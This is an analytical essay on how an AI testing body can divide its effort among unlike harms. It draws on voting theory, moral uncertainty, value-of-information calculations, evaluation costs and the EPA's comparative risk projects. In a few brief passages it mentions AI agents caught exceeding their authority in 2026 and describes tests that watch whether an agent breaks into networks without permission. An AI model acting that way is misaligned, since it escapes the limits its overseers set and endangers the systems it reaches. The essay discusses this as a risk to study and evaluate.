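Choosing by a simple majority of criteria can fail to produce a winner, because every plan may lose to another on most of the criteria. Suppose a testing body ranks three plans, for cyber, discrimination and misinformation harms, by the size of the harm, the speed of results and the lack of other testers. On size, the order is cyber, discrimination, misinformation. On speed, it is discrimination, misinformation, cyber. On the lack of other testers, it is misinformation, cyber, discrimination. Cyber then beats discrimination on two of the three criteria, discrimination beats misinformation on two, and misinformation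 beats cyber on two.

Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the five conditions that such a method should meet. With criteria in place of voters, they are:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The method works whatever rankings the criteria produce.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
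3. **Weak Pareto.** If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the result.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single criterion whose strict preferences always prevail.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second, and strict priority for one criterion fails the fourth because that criterion is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

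The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, fails the fifth. With four points for first place and one for last, misinformation leads discrimination by 9 to 8 in the scored example. Suppose new evidence shows that cyber misuse and loss of control both burden people more unequally than misinformation does, though still less than discrimination. Misinformation drops from second to last on that criterion and loses two points, so discrimination now leads by 8 to 7, even though the order of these two harms has not changed on any criterion.

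Relaxing the second condition doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined methods that are consistent about which options are better but allow some inconsistency about which are tied. In any such method that meets Arrow's other conditions, there is a group of criteria that settles the ranking of two options when they all agree, and any one of them is enough to block a ranking. If the group includes every criterion, the method can rank one option above another only when all the criteria agree, so it separates the four harms no better than dominance did.

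The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral values. She argued that a moral value, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method for combining values need not handle every possible ranking. This is persuasive for a panel comparing two past incidents, but less so for a testing body that writes its procedure before the year's evidence arrives. The meaning of "harm already occurring" may be fixed, but whether it ranks cyber misuse above misinformation can change within months.

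A testing body can also get around Arrow's theorem by using more information than rankings contain. Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strong each preference is helps only if the strengths can be compared with one another. For criteria, swing weights express that comparison.

Using grades partly solves this problem. If every criterion uses the same set of grades, such as "minor" or "severe", the testing body can rank the harms by their middle grades and satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. If the example's scores are treated as grades, discrimination comes first with a middle score of 80, followed by cyber misuse at 60, misinformation at 40 and loss of control at 0. But a grade has to mean the same thing on every criterion, and an 80 for harm already occurring was not meant to be as bad as an 80 for worst-case size. Making the grades match would require the kind of severity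 table that rated apartheid-like conditions as equal to a loss of $100 million.

### Dividing the budget among moral outlooks

All these methods are meant to produce one ranking or shortlist for the whole organisation. A testing body could instead divide its budget among the reasonable outlooks its members hold, and set the priorities for each part according to that outlook.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has divided its money this way for years and calls the practice *worldview diversification*. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four outlooks: one favours measurable gains in wellbeing, one the prevention of global catastrophes, one scientific progress, and one the inclusion of animals. They differ on what counts as good evidence as well as on what matters morally. A testing body might similarly have one outlook focused on irreversible disasters, another on damage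 measurable today, and a third on fair treatment.

A more obvious approach, averaging across outlooks weighted by their probability, fails because the answer depends on which unit is held fixed, as Open Philanthropy explained in 2018. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's life matters 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. On average, a chicken's life is worth 0.5% of a human's, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If value is measured in chicken lives instead, a human life is worth 100 of them on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is then astronomical, so helping the people is always better, even though the facts and probabilities are the same.

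*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) argues for dividing money among causes without measuring their value in a common unit. If people with different values didn't yet know which of them would control a large fortune, they might all agree that whoever got it should spend some on each person's most important causes, up to the point where extra money does much less good. The person who got the fortune would lose something by their own standards, but everyone else would gain a great deal by theirs. A public testing body is in a similar position, since it spends the money of people with all these different values.

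Philosophers have developed related ideas for individuals who are unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, trade votes and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A minority that might never win under majority rule therefore wins some of the time. If a testing body held a separate vote of this kind for each of 10,000 hours, the hours would be divided roughly in proportion to each side's number of delegates.

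Simple proportional shares can fail when each share is too small to achieve anything. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a flooded mine with giraffes in one shaft and canaries in the other. One theory favours saving the giraffes and the other the canaries, but if the bricks for blocking the water are divided between the shafts, all the animals die. A testing body would make the same mistake if it gave 500 hours each to two programmes that each need 800 hours to produce any results.

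Kaczmarek and colleagues propose giving each theory its own share of the resources and letting the theories trade. Suppose two theories have 500 hours each. Working alone, each could achieve 10 points by its own standards. Together they could run a large test of whether AI agents break into networks without permission. The results would count as evidence about loss of control under the first theory and about cyberattacks under the second. One design would give each theory 16 points, while another would give the first 12 and the second 19.

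The paper uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the two outlooks' gains over what each could achieve alone. The first design scores 6 × 6 = 36 and the second 2 × 9 = 18, so the rule selects the first. If the first outlook multiplied all its points by ten, both products would be ten times larger and the choice would stay the same. The rule can therefore be applied without converting one outlook's points into the other's.

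Fixed shares waste effort unless hours can be traded between harms. Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a fixed budget for each cause implies a different exchange rate between causes every year, because the opportunities change. Suppose another 100 hours of cyber testing this year would find six serious flaws, while the last 100 hours of discrimination testing find two cases. Next year the evaluation body loses early access to models, and the same 100 hours would find either one cyber flaw or five cases of discrimination. Lending 100 hours to cyber testing this year and returning them next year would find five more cyber flaws and three more cases of discrimination than fixed shares would. Minimum shares have the same problem whenever they prevent such a trade.

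Sempere accepts that trading between outlooks could solve the problem but considers it a hack, because the terms would depend on who bargained hardest. He would prefer funders to estimate directly how much they value different outcomes, which he thinks would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million out of a fortune of tens of billions. The American testing centre's entire annual budget is $10 million, so a small body like it might do better with an informal version of trading that Open Philanthropy suggested. When an exceptional opportunity arises under one outlook, such as brief access to an important unreleased model, the body gives up some ordinary work under the others to pursue it.

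One objection is that these shares are themselves weights. If fairness gets 20% of the hours and disaster prevention gets 50%, the testing body seems to have decided how much each matters.

Coefficient Giving replies that its shares reflect how credible it finds each outlook, and that it doesn't compare the results on a single scale. This distinction can change which harms get tested. Under the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the scored example, discrimination came last, and a body that funded harms in order of their totals might never reach it. A fairness outlook with a 10% share would get 1,000 of 10,000 hours however low discrimination's total was. Setting shares also doesn't require anyone to say how many biased rejections are as bad as a hospital attack.

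The objection still applies to the shares themselves. A larger share lets an outlook achieve more on its own, which improves its position in every deal, so the shares influence the result even when nobody compares the outcomes. Somebody has to choose the shares, and an outlook's credibility is no easier to measure than a criterion's importance.

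## Why the worst harm need not get the most testing

Weights, votes and shares show how much a harm matters, but not how much an hour of testing would help. Testing helps only if it leads somebody to make a better decision, and analysts call the expected improvement the *value of information*. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, calculate it for tests of toxic chemicals by estimating the current cost of mistaken decisions and how much of it a test would remove.

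### The value of a perfect test

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a probability p of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards will cause a loss L. Safeguards would prevent this loss completely and cost C, which is less than L. Assume for now that L and C are in the same unit.

Without a test, the developer can skip the safeguards and expect to lose pL, or install them and pay C. A sensible developer picks whichever is lower, so the expected cost is min(pL, C). With a perfect test, the developer pays for safeguards only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is pC. The test is worth the difference:

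value of a perfect test = min(pL, C) − pC

The figures in these two cases are invented:

| | Cyber misuse | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the model is dangerous (p)** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Loss if it is dangerous and unguarded (L)** | 100 | 40 |
| **Cost of safeguards (C)** | 10 | 10 |
| **Expected loss without safeguards (pL)** | 90 | 8 |
| **Best choice without a test** | Install safeguards, for 10 | Release unguarded, for 8 |
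| **Expected cost with a perfect test (pC)** | 9 | 2 |
| **Value of the test** | **1** | **6** |

The expected loss from cyber misuse is more than eleven times that from discrimination, so the developer would install the cyber safeguards even without a test. Testing for cyber misuse helps only in the one case in ten where it shows the safeguards are unnecessary, which saves 10. Without a discrimination test, the developer would release the model unchanged. One time in five, that test reveals a problem and the developer pays 10 to avoid losing 40, a gain of 30.

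A test is worth most when the chance of danger, p, equals C/L, because the developer then has no reason to prefer either choice. At that point it is worth C(1 − C/L), which is always less than C, the cost of the safeguards, however severe the harm. In the cyber case, a test could be worth at most 9, which would require the chance of danger to be 10%.

The gravest harm can still deserve the most testing, especially when safeguards are expensive. Suppose loss of control has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, and the only reliable safeguard is to delay the release for a year, at a cost of 1,000. The expected loss is only 100, so without a test the developer won't delay. A perfect test would be worth 0.0001 × (1,000,000 − 1,000), or almost 100. If a safeguard costing 10 worked as well, the developer should install it without waiting for a test, and the test would be worth just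 under 10.

The formula also assumes that developers act sensibly. Suppose the developer in the cyber case plans to release the model unguarded despite the 90% chance of danger, and only a test result would change that plan. A perfect test would cut the expected loss from 90 to 9, so it would be worth 81. A testing body therefore has to find out what developers will do without its tests, which may be very different from what they should do.

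### Missed dangers and false alarms

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. In the discrimination case, the expected loss with this test is 0.2 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 4. That is 4 less than with no test, so the test is worth two-thirds as much as a perfect one.

In the cyber case, the same test is worth nothing because the developer should keep the safeguards whatever the result. Even a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 90% to 67%. A pass could justify removing the safeguards only if the test missed fewer than about 1 in 90 dangerous models. A developer who removed them after a pass on the current test would raise the expected cost from 10 to about 25.

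AI evaluations can miss capabilities that appear only when agents can use more tokens. In the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in one set of cyber tests took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens a task, the leading models seemed able to complete cyber tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours, but with 50 million the estimate rose to 14 hours. Testing only at the lower limit would have given decision-makers false reassurance.

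Cheap tests can also exaggerate a danger. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. That left open whether AI could help a novice do the work. In a trial that summer, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Those percentages represent four people and five, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect, and models have improved since. But anyone who relied on the exam scores would have expected a much bigger difference.

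### Results that nobody uses, or that come too late

If the developer in the discrimination case has only a 50% chance of responding to a bad result, even a perfect test is worth 3 instead of 6.

The two cases also call for different responses. The discrimination test helps when a developer believes a warning, while the cyber test helps only when a developer believes a finding that the system is safe and drops unnecessary safeguards. The UK institute declined to certify any system as safe, so it would probably get little benefit from the cyber test.

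Delay also reduces a test's value. Suppose the result for discrimination arrives halfway through the model's time in use. Half the loss has happened by then, and safeguards for the remaining time would cost 5 and prevent a loss of 20. The test is then worth 0.2 × 15 = 3, even though it is perfectly accurate.

Hagiwara and colleagues' method accounts for this harm from delay because people keep ingesting a chemical while toxicologists study it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used the method to compare the traditional two-year rodent study with a five-day animal study that is cheaper but presumably less certain. According to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, the quicker study was the better choice in most of the scenarios the agency considered.

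### When a cheap test is worth running

In the 1980s the economist Lester Lave and the public health researcher Gilbert Omenn applied this kind of reasoning to cancer tests. Regulators relied on an experiment in which toxicologists gave rats and mice high doses of a chemical for about two years and then looked for tumours. Testing one chemical this way could cost $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubts Raised on Testing for Carcinogens*. American companies were making or processing at least 50,000 chemicals, so testing them all could have cost $50 billion.

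Omenn and Lave (1986) concluded in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity* that much cheaper laboratory tests had become accurate enough to screen the chemicals that nobody had tested properly. In 1988, they and two colleagues calculated what the rodent experiment was worth. Rats and mice gave the same result for only 70% of chemicals. People resemble rodents less than rats resemble mice, so the researchers estimated that the experiment could predict human cancer correctly at most 70% of the time. They then put a cost on the extra cancers when the experiment missed a carcinogen and on the lost benefits when it wrongly flagged a harmless product. They found that the experiment wasn't worth its price for most chemicals.

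In the discrimination case, a test that was right 70% of the time, for dangerous and safe models alike, would be worth 1.8, less than a third as much as a perfect test. It would be worth running at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 2.

Lave's group recommended using several of the cheap tests together. If three tests are each right 70% of the time, their majority answer is right about 78% of the time, and its value in the discrimination case rises to 3. At a cost of 0.2 each, all three would be well worth running.

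That calculation assumes the tests err independently. Raymond Tennant, a researcher at the US National Toxicology Program, studied four cheap tests and found that all four missed the three most potent carcinogens. The tests worked well for chemicals that damage genes directly but missed those that cause cancer in other ways. Adding more tests that missed the same chemicals would not have helped. Similarly, four cyber evaluations that all stop agents at the same token limit would all miss what the agents could do only with more tokens.

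### Testing in tiers

Evaluators can also use a cheap test to choose which models get an expensive one. Vanschoren (2025) proposes this in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the Joint Research Centre. Every general-purpose model would take a low-cost set of ability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above an ability threshold or raised a warning on the quick checks would go on to more rigorous tests for particular risks. Models meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis or running critical infrastructure, would get the rigorous tests whatever their scores.

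Screening every model and fully evaluating only those flagged can save a lot of time. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, a screen takes 1 hour per model, and a full evaluation takes 50. Fully evaluating every model would take 5,000 hours. If the screen flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 18 of the 90 safe ones, the two steps take 100 + 27 × 50 = 1,450 hours, but one dangerous model never gets a full evaluation. That may be acceptable if users could report the harm and the developer could fix it. If the harm might be irreversible, the testing body should make the screen more sensitive and accept more false alarms.

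No single screening test suits all four harms. An ability test is a sensible way to rule out serious cyber misuse, since a model that can't find flaws in software can't help an attacker much. But it works poorly for discrimination, because a weak model can be as biased as a strong one. Vanschoren accepts that models without leading abilities can still be risky.

For loss of control, the difficulty is the quality of the screening test. Vanschoren describes cyber testing as fairly mature but says tests for loss of control are at an early stage. The plan therefore uses a low-effort version of an undeveloped test to identify which models need a closer look.

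### Dividing hours at the margin

A testing body also has to decide how many hours to give each programme, so it needs to know what another hour would add. Each extra hour usually adds less as a programme grows. Running the career-advice question 100 times for each group of teenagers would measure the gap of 80 percentage points to within about 8 points either way. Narrowing that margin to 4 points takes 400 runs for each group, and narrowing it to 2 takes 1,600.

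If each extra hour of testing always added less than the one before, the body could keep moving hours to wherever the next one would add most, until the last hour spent on each programme added the same amount. This method is unreliable when a programme needs setup time before it produces results. In the invented figures below, the agent programme produces nothing in its first 100 hours because staff are still building a mock network.

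| Hours spent | Total value of bias tests | Total value of agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 50 | 0 |
| **200** | 70 | 40 |
| **300** | 78 | 55 |
| **400** | 81 | 60 |

With 400 hours, the best plan is to spend 200 on each programme, worth a total of 110. A manager who assigned the hours 100 at a time, always to the programme with the bigger immediate gain, would never start the agent tests and would end up with 81. With only 200 hours, spending them all on bias tests is worth 70, compared with 50 for an even split.

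A mock network can last for several years, though. Suppose the body has 200 hours a year, and 100 hours of agent tests are worth 40 once the network exists. An even split is then worth 50 in the first year and 90 in each later year. By the end of the second year it has caught up with the plan that tests only for bias, and by the end of the third it leads by 230 to 210. A manager who plans one year at a time would miss this. The network may need rebuilding as models improve, however, which would reduce this advantage.

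Individual tests have minimum sizes too. The AI Security Institute is trying to establish "minimum informative budgets" for agent tests by checking whether more computing power would still let a model solve harder tasks. If a body can't provide that minimum, it can't tell from a low score whether the model is weak or the test was too short.

An hour of testing adds less when somebody else is about to run the same test. If there is an 80% chance that a university will publish an equally good result in time, a test worth 6 adds only 1.2. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists each paying to run much the same tests, because hardly anyone publishes the detailed results that others could reuse. Some repetition is still useful, because a company's statement that its own model is safe may not change anyone's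 decision until an outsider confirms it.

Other tests are worth more than they seem because their results are relevant to several harm areas. An agent that can break into a network on request has the skills to do so without permission. Vanschoren lists how long a task an agent can complete on its own as relevant to loss of control, and the UK institute uses a similar measure for cyber skills.

Suppose a cyber team can spend 200 hours on a hacking test worth 50, or on an agent test worth 40 for cyber misuse and 25 for loss of control. If managers judge the team only on cyber misuse, it will choose the hacking test, even though the agent test is worth 65 to the organisation. The agent test covers loss of control only in part, because a test of skill doesn't show whether an agent would break into a system without being told to. To find that out, testers have to give the agent a harmless task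 and watch what it does.

### What tests cost

Automated bias tests are cheap to run. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, has about 58,000 questions of roughly 150 tokens each, so a model has to read about 9 million tokens. At the prices Hugging Face quoted in April 2026, that costs about $1 for a cheap model and $130 for an expensive one. The answers add little to the cost unless the model reasons at length. Testers can often use fewer questions, too. Researchers have cut a set of 14,000 exam questions to 100 and still estimated models' scores to within about 2%.

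Agent tests cost much more because each task can take many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight sets of tasks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a popular set of software problems costs several hundred dollars, and that running the most expensive model on another set costs more than $2,200. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers skipped one model on a set of web tasks because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

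Those prices are for running each test once, and agents are unreliable. Hugging Face cites a test on which agents succeeded 60% of the time in a single run but only 25% when they had to succeed in all eight runs. The leaderboard's researchers spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine sets of tasks. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that costs like these can exclude independent testers. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that testing new abilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year. The speaker argues that this is worth paying for because abilities that are expensive to run today soon become cheap. An expensive test can therefore give early warning of what many people will be able to do later.

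Studies with human participants vary even more in cost. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) budgets $11,000 to $15,000 for a one-hour online study with about 750 participants, mostly to pay them. The biology trial needed a laboratory and 153 people over eight weeks, so it must have cost far more. Most of these figures also leave out the salaries of test designers, which may be the largest expense for a body with few specialists.

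### The pull of what is easy to measure

A tester could run all of BBQ on an expensive model about 2,000 times for the price of repeating the agent tests eight times. This low cost is a good reason to run some bias tests, but not to run BBQ a 2,000th time. A test that costs a hundredth as much needs to bring only a hundredth of the benefit to be equally worthwhile.

The temptation to run easier tests is strongest when a testing body counts the models it tests instead of the decisions its tests affect. A manager with a target for the number of models tested will prefer another round of multiple-choice questions to another month spent building a test network, because the questions will produce a score on schedule and the network may fail.

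Careless value-of-information analysis can make the problem worse. If an analyst has no reliable estimate for an unrecoverable loss of control, a manager might treat the missing figure as zero. Yet a test is worth most when people don't know what to do. A rough study of a new question may change more decisions than the tenth precise study of a familiar one. Early attempts also help testers build better tests, a benefit left out of calculations for a single model release.

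A test isn't valuable just because it is difficult or concerns a catastrophe. For example, a test for loss of control would change nothing if both the people who fear it and the people who find it implausible would explain away any result. Before starting, testers could ask both groups which results would change their minds, and redesign the test if none would.

### What remains without a common scale

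All the calculations so far measured hacked companies, biased advice and the cost of safeguards in one unit. Without that unit, it helps to split a test's value into the chance that it changes a decision and the improvement if it does. The perfect cyber test has a 10% chance of gaining 10, and the perfect discrimination test has a 20% chance of gaining 30. Testers can compare the two chances even if the harms have nothing in common. They can't compare the gains without deciding how much each harm counts relative to the other, and Hagiwara and colleagues caution that the values analysts assign to outcomes such as deaths can strongly affect the result.

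Even the chance that a test will change a decision depends on a value judgement about how much danger justifies safeguards, but people can make that judgement for one harm at a time. Hagiwara and colleagues describe an official who sets a maximum acceptable risk for a chemical in advance. The official acts if there is at least a 95% chance that the risk is above the limit, does nothing if there is at least a 95% chance that it is below, and otherwise asks for more tests. A developer could similarly commit to delaying a release if an agent completes a particular simulated attack. Testers could then estimate how likely a test is to trigger the delay without comparing cyberattacks with discrimination.

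A testing body can use these chances alone to drop tests that wouldn't change any decision and to choose between tests that bear on the same decision. It shouldn't rank all its tests this way, because a test may be more likely to change a trivial decision that is finely balanced than an important one that is nearly settled.

Estimating how likely each set of tests is to change a decision can also narrow a disagreement about how to weigh different harms. Suppose 500 hours of cyber tests have a 20% chance of changing a decision about safeguards, and 500 hours of tests for loss of control have a 5% chance of changing a decision about a release. The cyber tests are the better choice if improving the safeguards decision matters more than a quarter as much as improving the release decision. Officials who can't agree on an exact ratio might all agree that it is well above a quarter, or that it is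 well below. This works less well when the chances are uncertain. If the 5% could be anything from 1% to 20%, the break-even ratio could be anything from a twentieth to one, and officials with ordinary differences in values could again disagree about which tests to run.

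## What happened when agencies ranked unlike risks

In the late 1980s, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to compare all the harms they might work on, from radon in basements to vanishing wetlands, to find out which deserved more effort. They had no common unit for these harms. Nearly forty states, cities and tribes later ran their own versions. Other agencies have since had to weigh terrorist attacks against floods, or choose which of thousands of chemicals to test. Participants learned a good deal from these exercises, but the exercises shifted much less money than their organisers had hoped.

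### Thirty-one problems on four lists

EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) began in 1986, when Lee Thomas, who ran the agency, asked for the comparison. About 75 senior managers and specialists spent roughly nine months on it.

*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) is an insider's account, written while Morgenstern directed the agency's policy analysis office. EPA enforced nine major laws, which together required more than it could do. None specified which goals to drop, and Congress did not accept the excuse that staff had been busy with something more important. Each year, every programme's budget was set a little above or below the previous year's. Hardly anyone asked whether the same money would do more good in another programme.

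The staff divided pollution into 31 problems, mostly following existing programmes, and split into four groups. Each group ranked the problems by one kind of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, or "welfare", which covered harms such as hazy views and corroded materials. Nobody merged the four lists or decided that one kind of risk mattered more than another.

They also ignored how easy each risk was to reduce, whether people took it voluntarily, how fairly it was distributed, and whether EPA was legally required to address it. Morgenstern admits that leaving out the ease of reduction had a political advantage, because rankings that nobody could turn directly into a budget were less threatening to the people making them.

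No problem ranked high on all four lists, and none ranked low on all four. The following examples come from Morgenstern's summary of the rankings, EPA's own priorities and national opinion polls:

| Problem | Cancer and other illness | Ecosystems and welfare | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indoor air pollution, apart from radon** | High | Low | Low | Low |
| **Workers' exposure to chemicals** | High | Low | Low | Medium |
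| **Global warming** | Low | High | Low | Low |
| **Hazardous waste sites** | Medium or low | Medium or low | High | High |

EPA's effort matched the polls better than it matched the risk estimates of the agency's own staff. This finding made the study famous, but it doesn't show that EPA was wasting money.

EPA staff had ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, and a risk can be small because an agency spends heavily on controlling it. Industrial water pollution was one example, and cutting the programme might have brought the pollution back. Morgenstern thought this didn't explain why the risks from hazardous waste looked low, since nobody had spent large sums on them in the past. Still, the lists were a better guide to where EPA should add effort than to where it could safely cut. A list of AI harms would have the same limitation. If cyber misuse were rare because developers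 and governments tested for it before every release, its low rank would not justify ending those tests.

Some of the mismatch also arose because several of the 31 problems, such as dangerous consumer products, were mainly another agency's job. EPA's low effort on them did not mean that the government was neglecting them.

The staff had to rely on their own judgement more than they had expected. They had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, enough to call the risk from those 30 moderately high, but almost nothing on hundreds or thousands of others. The others might have added much more risk, or the 30 might have been the worst, since EPA might have studied the most suspicious chemicals first. Anyone judging the risk of loss of control from the AI agents caught exceeding their authority in 2026 has to make the same kind of guess.

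By the end, the participants were confident in their rankings, including scientists who at first were disturbed by the leaps of judgement. Morgenstern treats this confidence as a good sign, but it's weak evidence of accuracy, because people who spend nine months agreeing on a list have a strong motive to believe in it.

### The scientific advisers' review

William Reilly took over EPA in 1989 and asked its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to check the agency's risk rankings. He also asked the board to merge, as far as possible, the two health rankings into one and the ecological and welfare rankings into another. Thirty-nine scientists, engineers and managers took part, and EPA published their conclusions as *Reducing Risk* (1990).

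The health panel doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data then available. EPA's advisers also criticised the list of problems because it mixed pollutants, such as those in drinking water, with sources of pollution, such as oil spills, and groups of people, such as workers, so one chemical could count under several headings. The list also left out habitat loss and declining genetic diversity, both of which the advisers considered very serious. The board named a few high-risk problems for human health and a few for the natural world, but did not rank the two groups against each other.

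The board told EPA to aim for the best opportunities to reduce risk, which are not always found where the risk is greatest, so its advice differed from "worst things first". It also told the agency to attach as much importance to ecological risk as to human health, but never said how many acres of wetland were as important as one case of illness. This was closer to a minimum share for ecological risk than to an exchange rate, and a warning that EPA had neglected ecological harm because the damage was slow and hard to notice.

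The passage most relevant to loss of control is about harms that are widespread and slow to reverse, such as climate change and the thinning ozone layer. The advisers thought some of these deserved a high ranking even on incomplete data, and compared early action to "a kind of insurance premium". The comparison is a good reason not to rank a harm last merely because nobody can measure it. But insurers set premiums by estimating how often they will have to pay out, and the advisers offered no way to set the premium when nobody can make that estimate.

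### What happened to the budget

EPA's leaders could not freely move money to match the new rankings. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that EPA got its authority from a dozen or so separate laws with different standards, which left it little room to set agency-wide priorities. Congress had written those laws in response to public concern, which helps explain why spending followed the polls.

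The most encouraging figures come from an EPA analyst, Gutenson (1997), in *Comparative Risk*. Higher-risk areas made up 18% of the agency's proposed budget for 1993 and about 30% for 1994. Gutenson doesn't credit the rankings with this increase, and says that EPA had no overall process for making such decisions. The figures are for proposed rather than actual spending, and the twelve areas they cover include drinking water and ordinary air pollution, which EPA would have had to work on whatever the rankings showed. The increase is large for a single year, but it doesn't establish that comparing risks changed what the agency did.

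Comparative risk assessment never became the normal way to set federal budgets. By the 1990s EPA routinely used risk assessment for individual chemicals and regulations, where analysts could calculate the cost of preventing one case of cancer. Risk assessment had far less influence on how the agency chose between programmes, where no such figure existed.

### Nearly forty local versions

From 1988, EPA helped states and cities run similar projects. By 1997 there were 39, some finished and others under way. Participants usually ranked the risks first, and were then supposed to compare ways of reducing them and choose priorities.

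Jones (1997), in *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?*, reports that the second phase was never as rigorous as the first, and that most projects abandoned priority-setting before they finished. They had learned which problems were large but not which ones they could address at a reasonable cost. Meanwhile, legislatures kept passing budgets, and existing programmes defended their own. Agency leaders in Washington State and Seattle used their political influence to act on the results, but Jones writes that even there nobody moved resources from a low-risk problem to a high-risk one.

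This finding is more convincing than most negative findings because Jones ran an institute that supported such projects and had good reason to report successes. Gutenson, whose EPA office promoted the projects, agrees that large, sudden changes in spending were not typical.

*Comparative Risk and the States* (Resources, 1996), by Richard Minard, who had directed Vermont's project, describes Washington State slightly differently. When the state's Department of Ecology had to make cuts, it used what it had learned to choose the least damaging ones instead of cutting every programme by the same percentage. The two accounts are compatible, since a department can cut its least useful work without spending the savings on anything else. A ranking may even be easier to use when the budget is shrinking, because managers have to take money from some programmes anyway.

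Other projects led to new work. Hawaii and Vermont set up indoor air programmes, and Hawaii began testing children for lead. Ohio's governor put $500,000 into environmental education. In Norfolk, Virginia, a project on one polluted river attracted almost $1 million for surveys, wetland restoration and the removal of abandoned boats. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway. Most of it involved starting something new, which is much easier than taking money from a programme that already has staff and supporters.

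A group in north-east Ohio found a way around that obstacle. After ranking the risks, it worked on problems that no existing agency was leading on, so it didn't have to fight over anyone's budget. The approach suited a university-based project with no programmes of its own to protect, but Jones cautions that it offers less guidance to an agency with many legal duties.

### When the states tried to use one unit

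Early supporters of these projects hoped that "risk" would become the common scale, but Minard reports that people in the states soon gave up on this. Washington and Colorado commissioned estimates of environmental damage in dollars, then discarded or played down most of them. The staff didn't trust the numbers, and they feared that a dollar figure would dominate every later discussion simply because it was easy to compare.

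Vermont began with eleven public meetings and a survey that drew more than 400 responses. A volunteer committee then reduced the concerns people had raised to seven criteria for quality of life, including fairness, peace of mind and the interests of future generations. Economists on the project calculated some of the costs of pollution but were rarely willing to add them up, because so many were missing. Minard describes the aim as organising the data on as few scales as possible, "but no fewer".

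According to Minard, the participants found fairness remarkably easy to apply once they had a working definition. This matters for discrimination, the AI harm that evaluators are most likely to miss if they measure all damage in a single unit. Judging whether a risk falls unfairly on some people can be manageable even when nobody can say how much unfairness is as bad as a given amount of illness.

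Some projects got stuck on procedure. In Maine, a subcommittee spent six months designing a two-day meeting to rank the risks, and the participants overhauled its plan within the first three hours. The project took three years. California produced one of the most thorough technical analyses of any state but, as of 1997, had not ranked any risks.

The local rankings are also hard to compare. Konisky (1999), in *Comparative Risk Projects*, developed a method for combining them and used 39 completed health rankings to identify the ten problems that projects most often considered serious. Two years earlier, Jones had looked at rankings from different projects, found no dramatic trends, and warned against drawing conclusions from the collection. Konisky's ten problems are a reasonable place to start a discussion, but the 39 rankings weren't independent, because most of the projects had copied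 their methods from EPA. A problem also can't appear among the top ten if few projects listed it.

### Whether the worst should come first

In November 1992, supporters and critics of EPA's approach met for three days in Annapolis, Maryland. *Worst things first?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects their papers. Most participants agreed that there were several legitimate ways to set environmental priorities, but they disagreed about whether those ways could work together.

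Critics offered three alternatives to ranking by risk. One was prevention, in which the government would change how factories and farms worked so that they produced less pollution of every kind. Another was to concentrate on problems for which better technology was within reach. The third was fairness. The sociologist Robert Bullard, whose contribution was *Unequal Environmental Protection* (1994), had spent years documenting how waste sites and polluting industries ended up in black and poor neighbourhoods. A ranking by national totals can hide this pattern, because a hundred illnesses in one town count the same as a hundred spread across the country.

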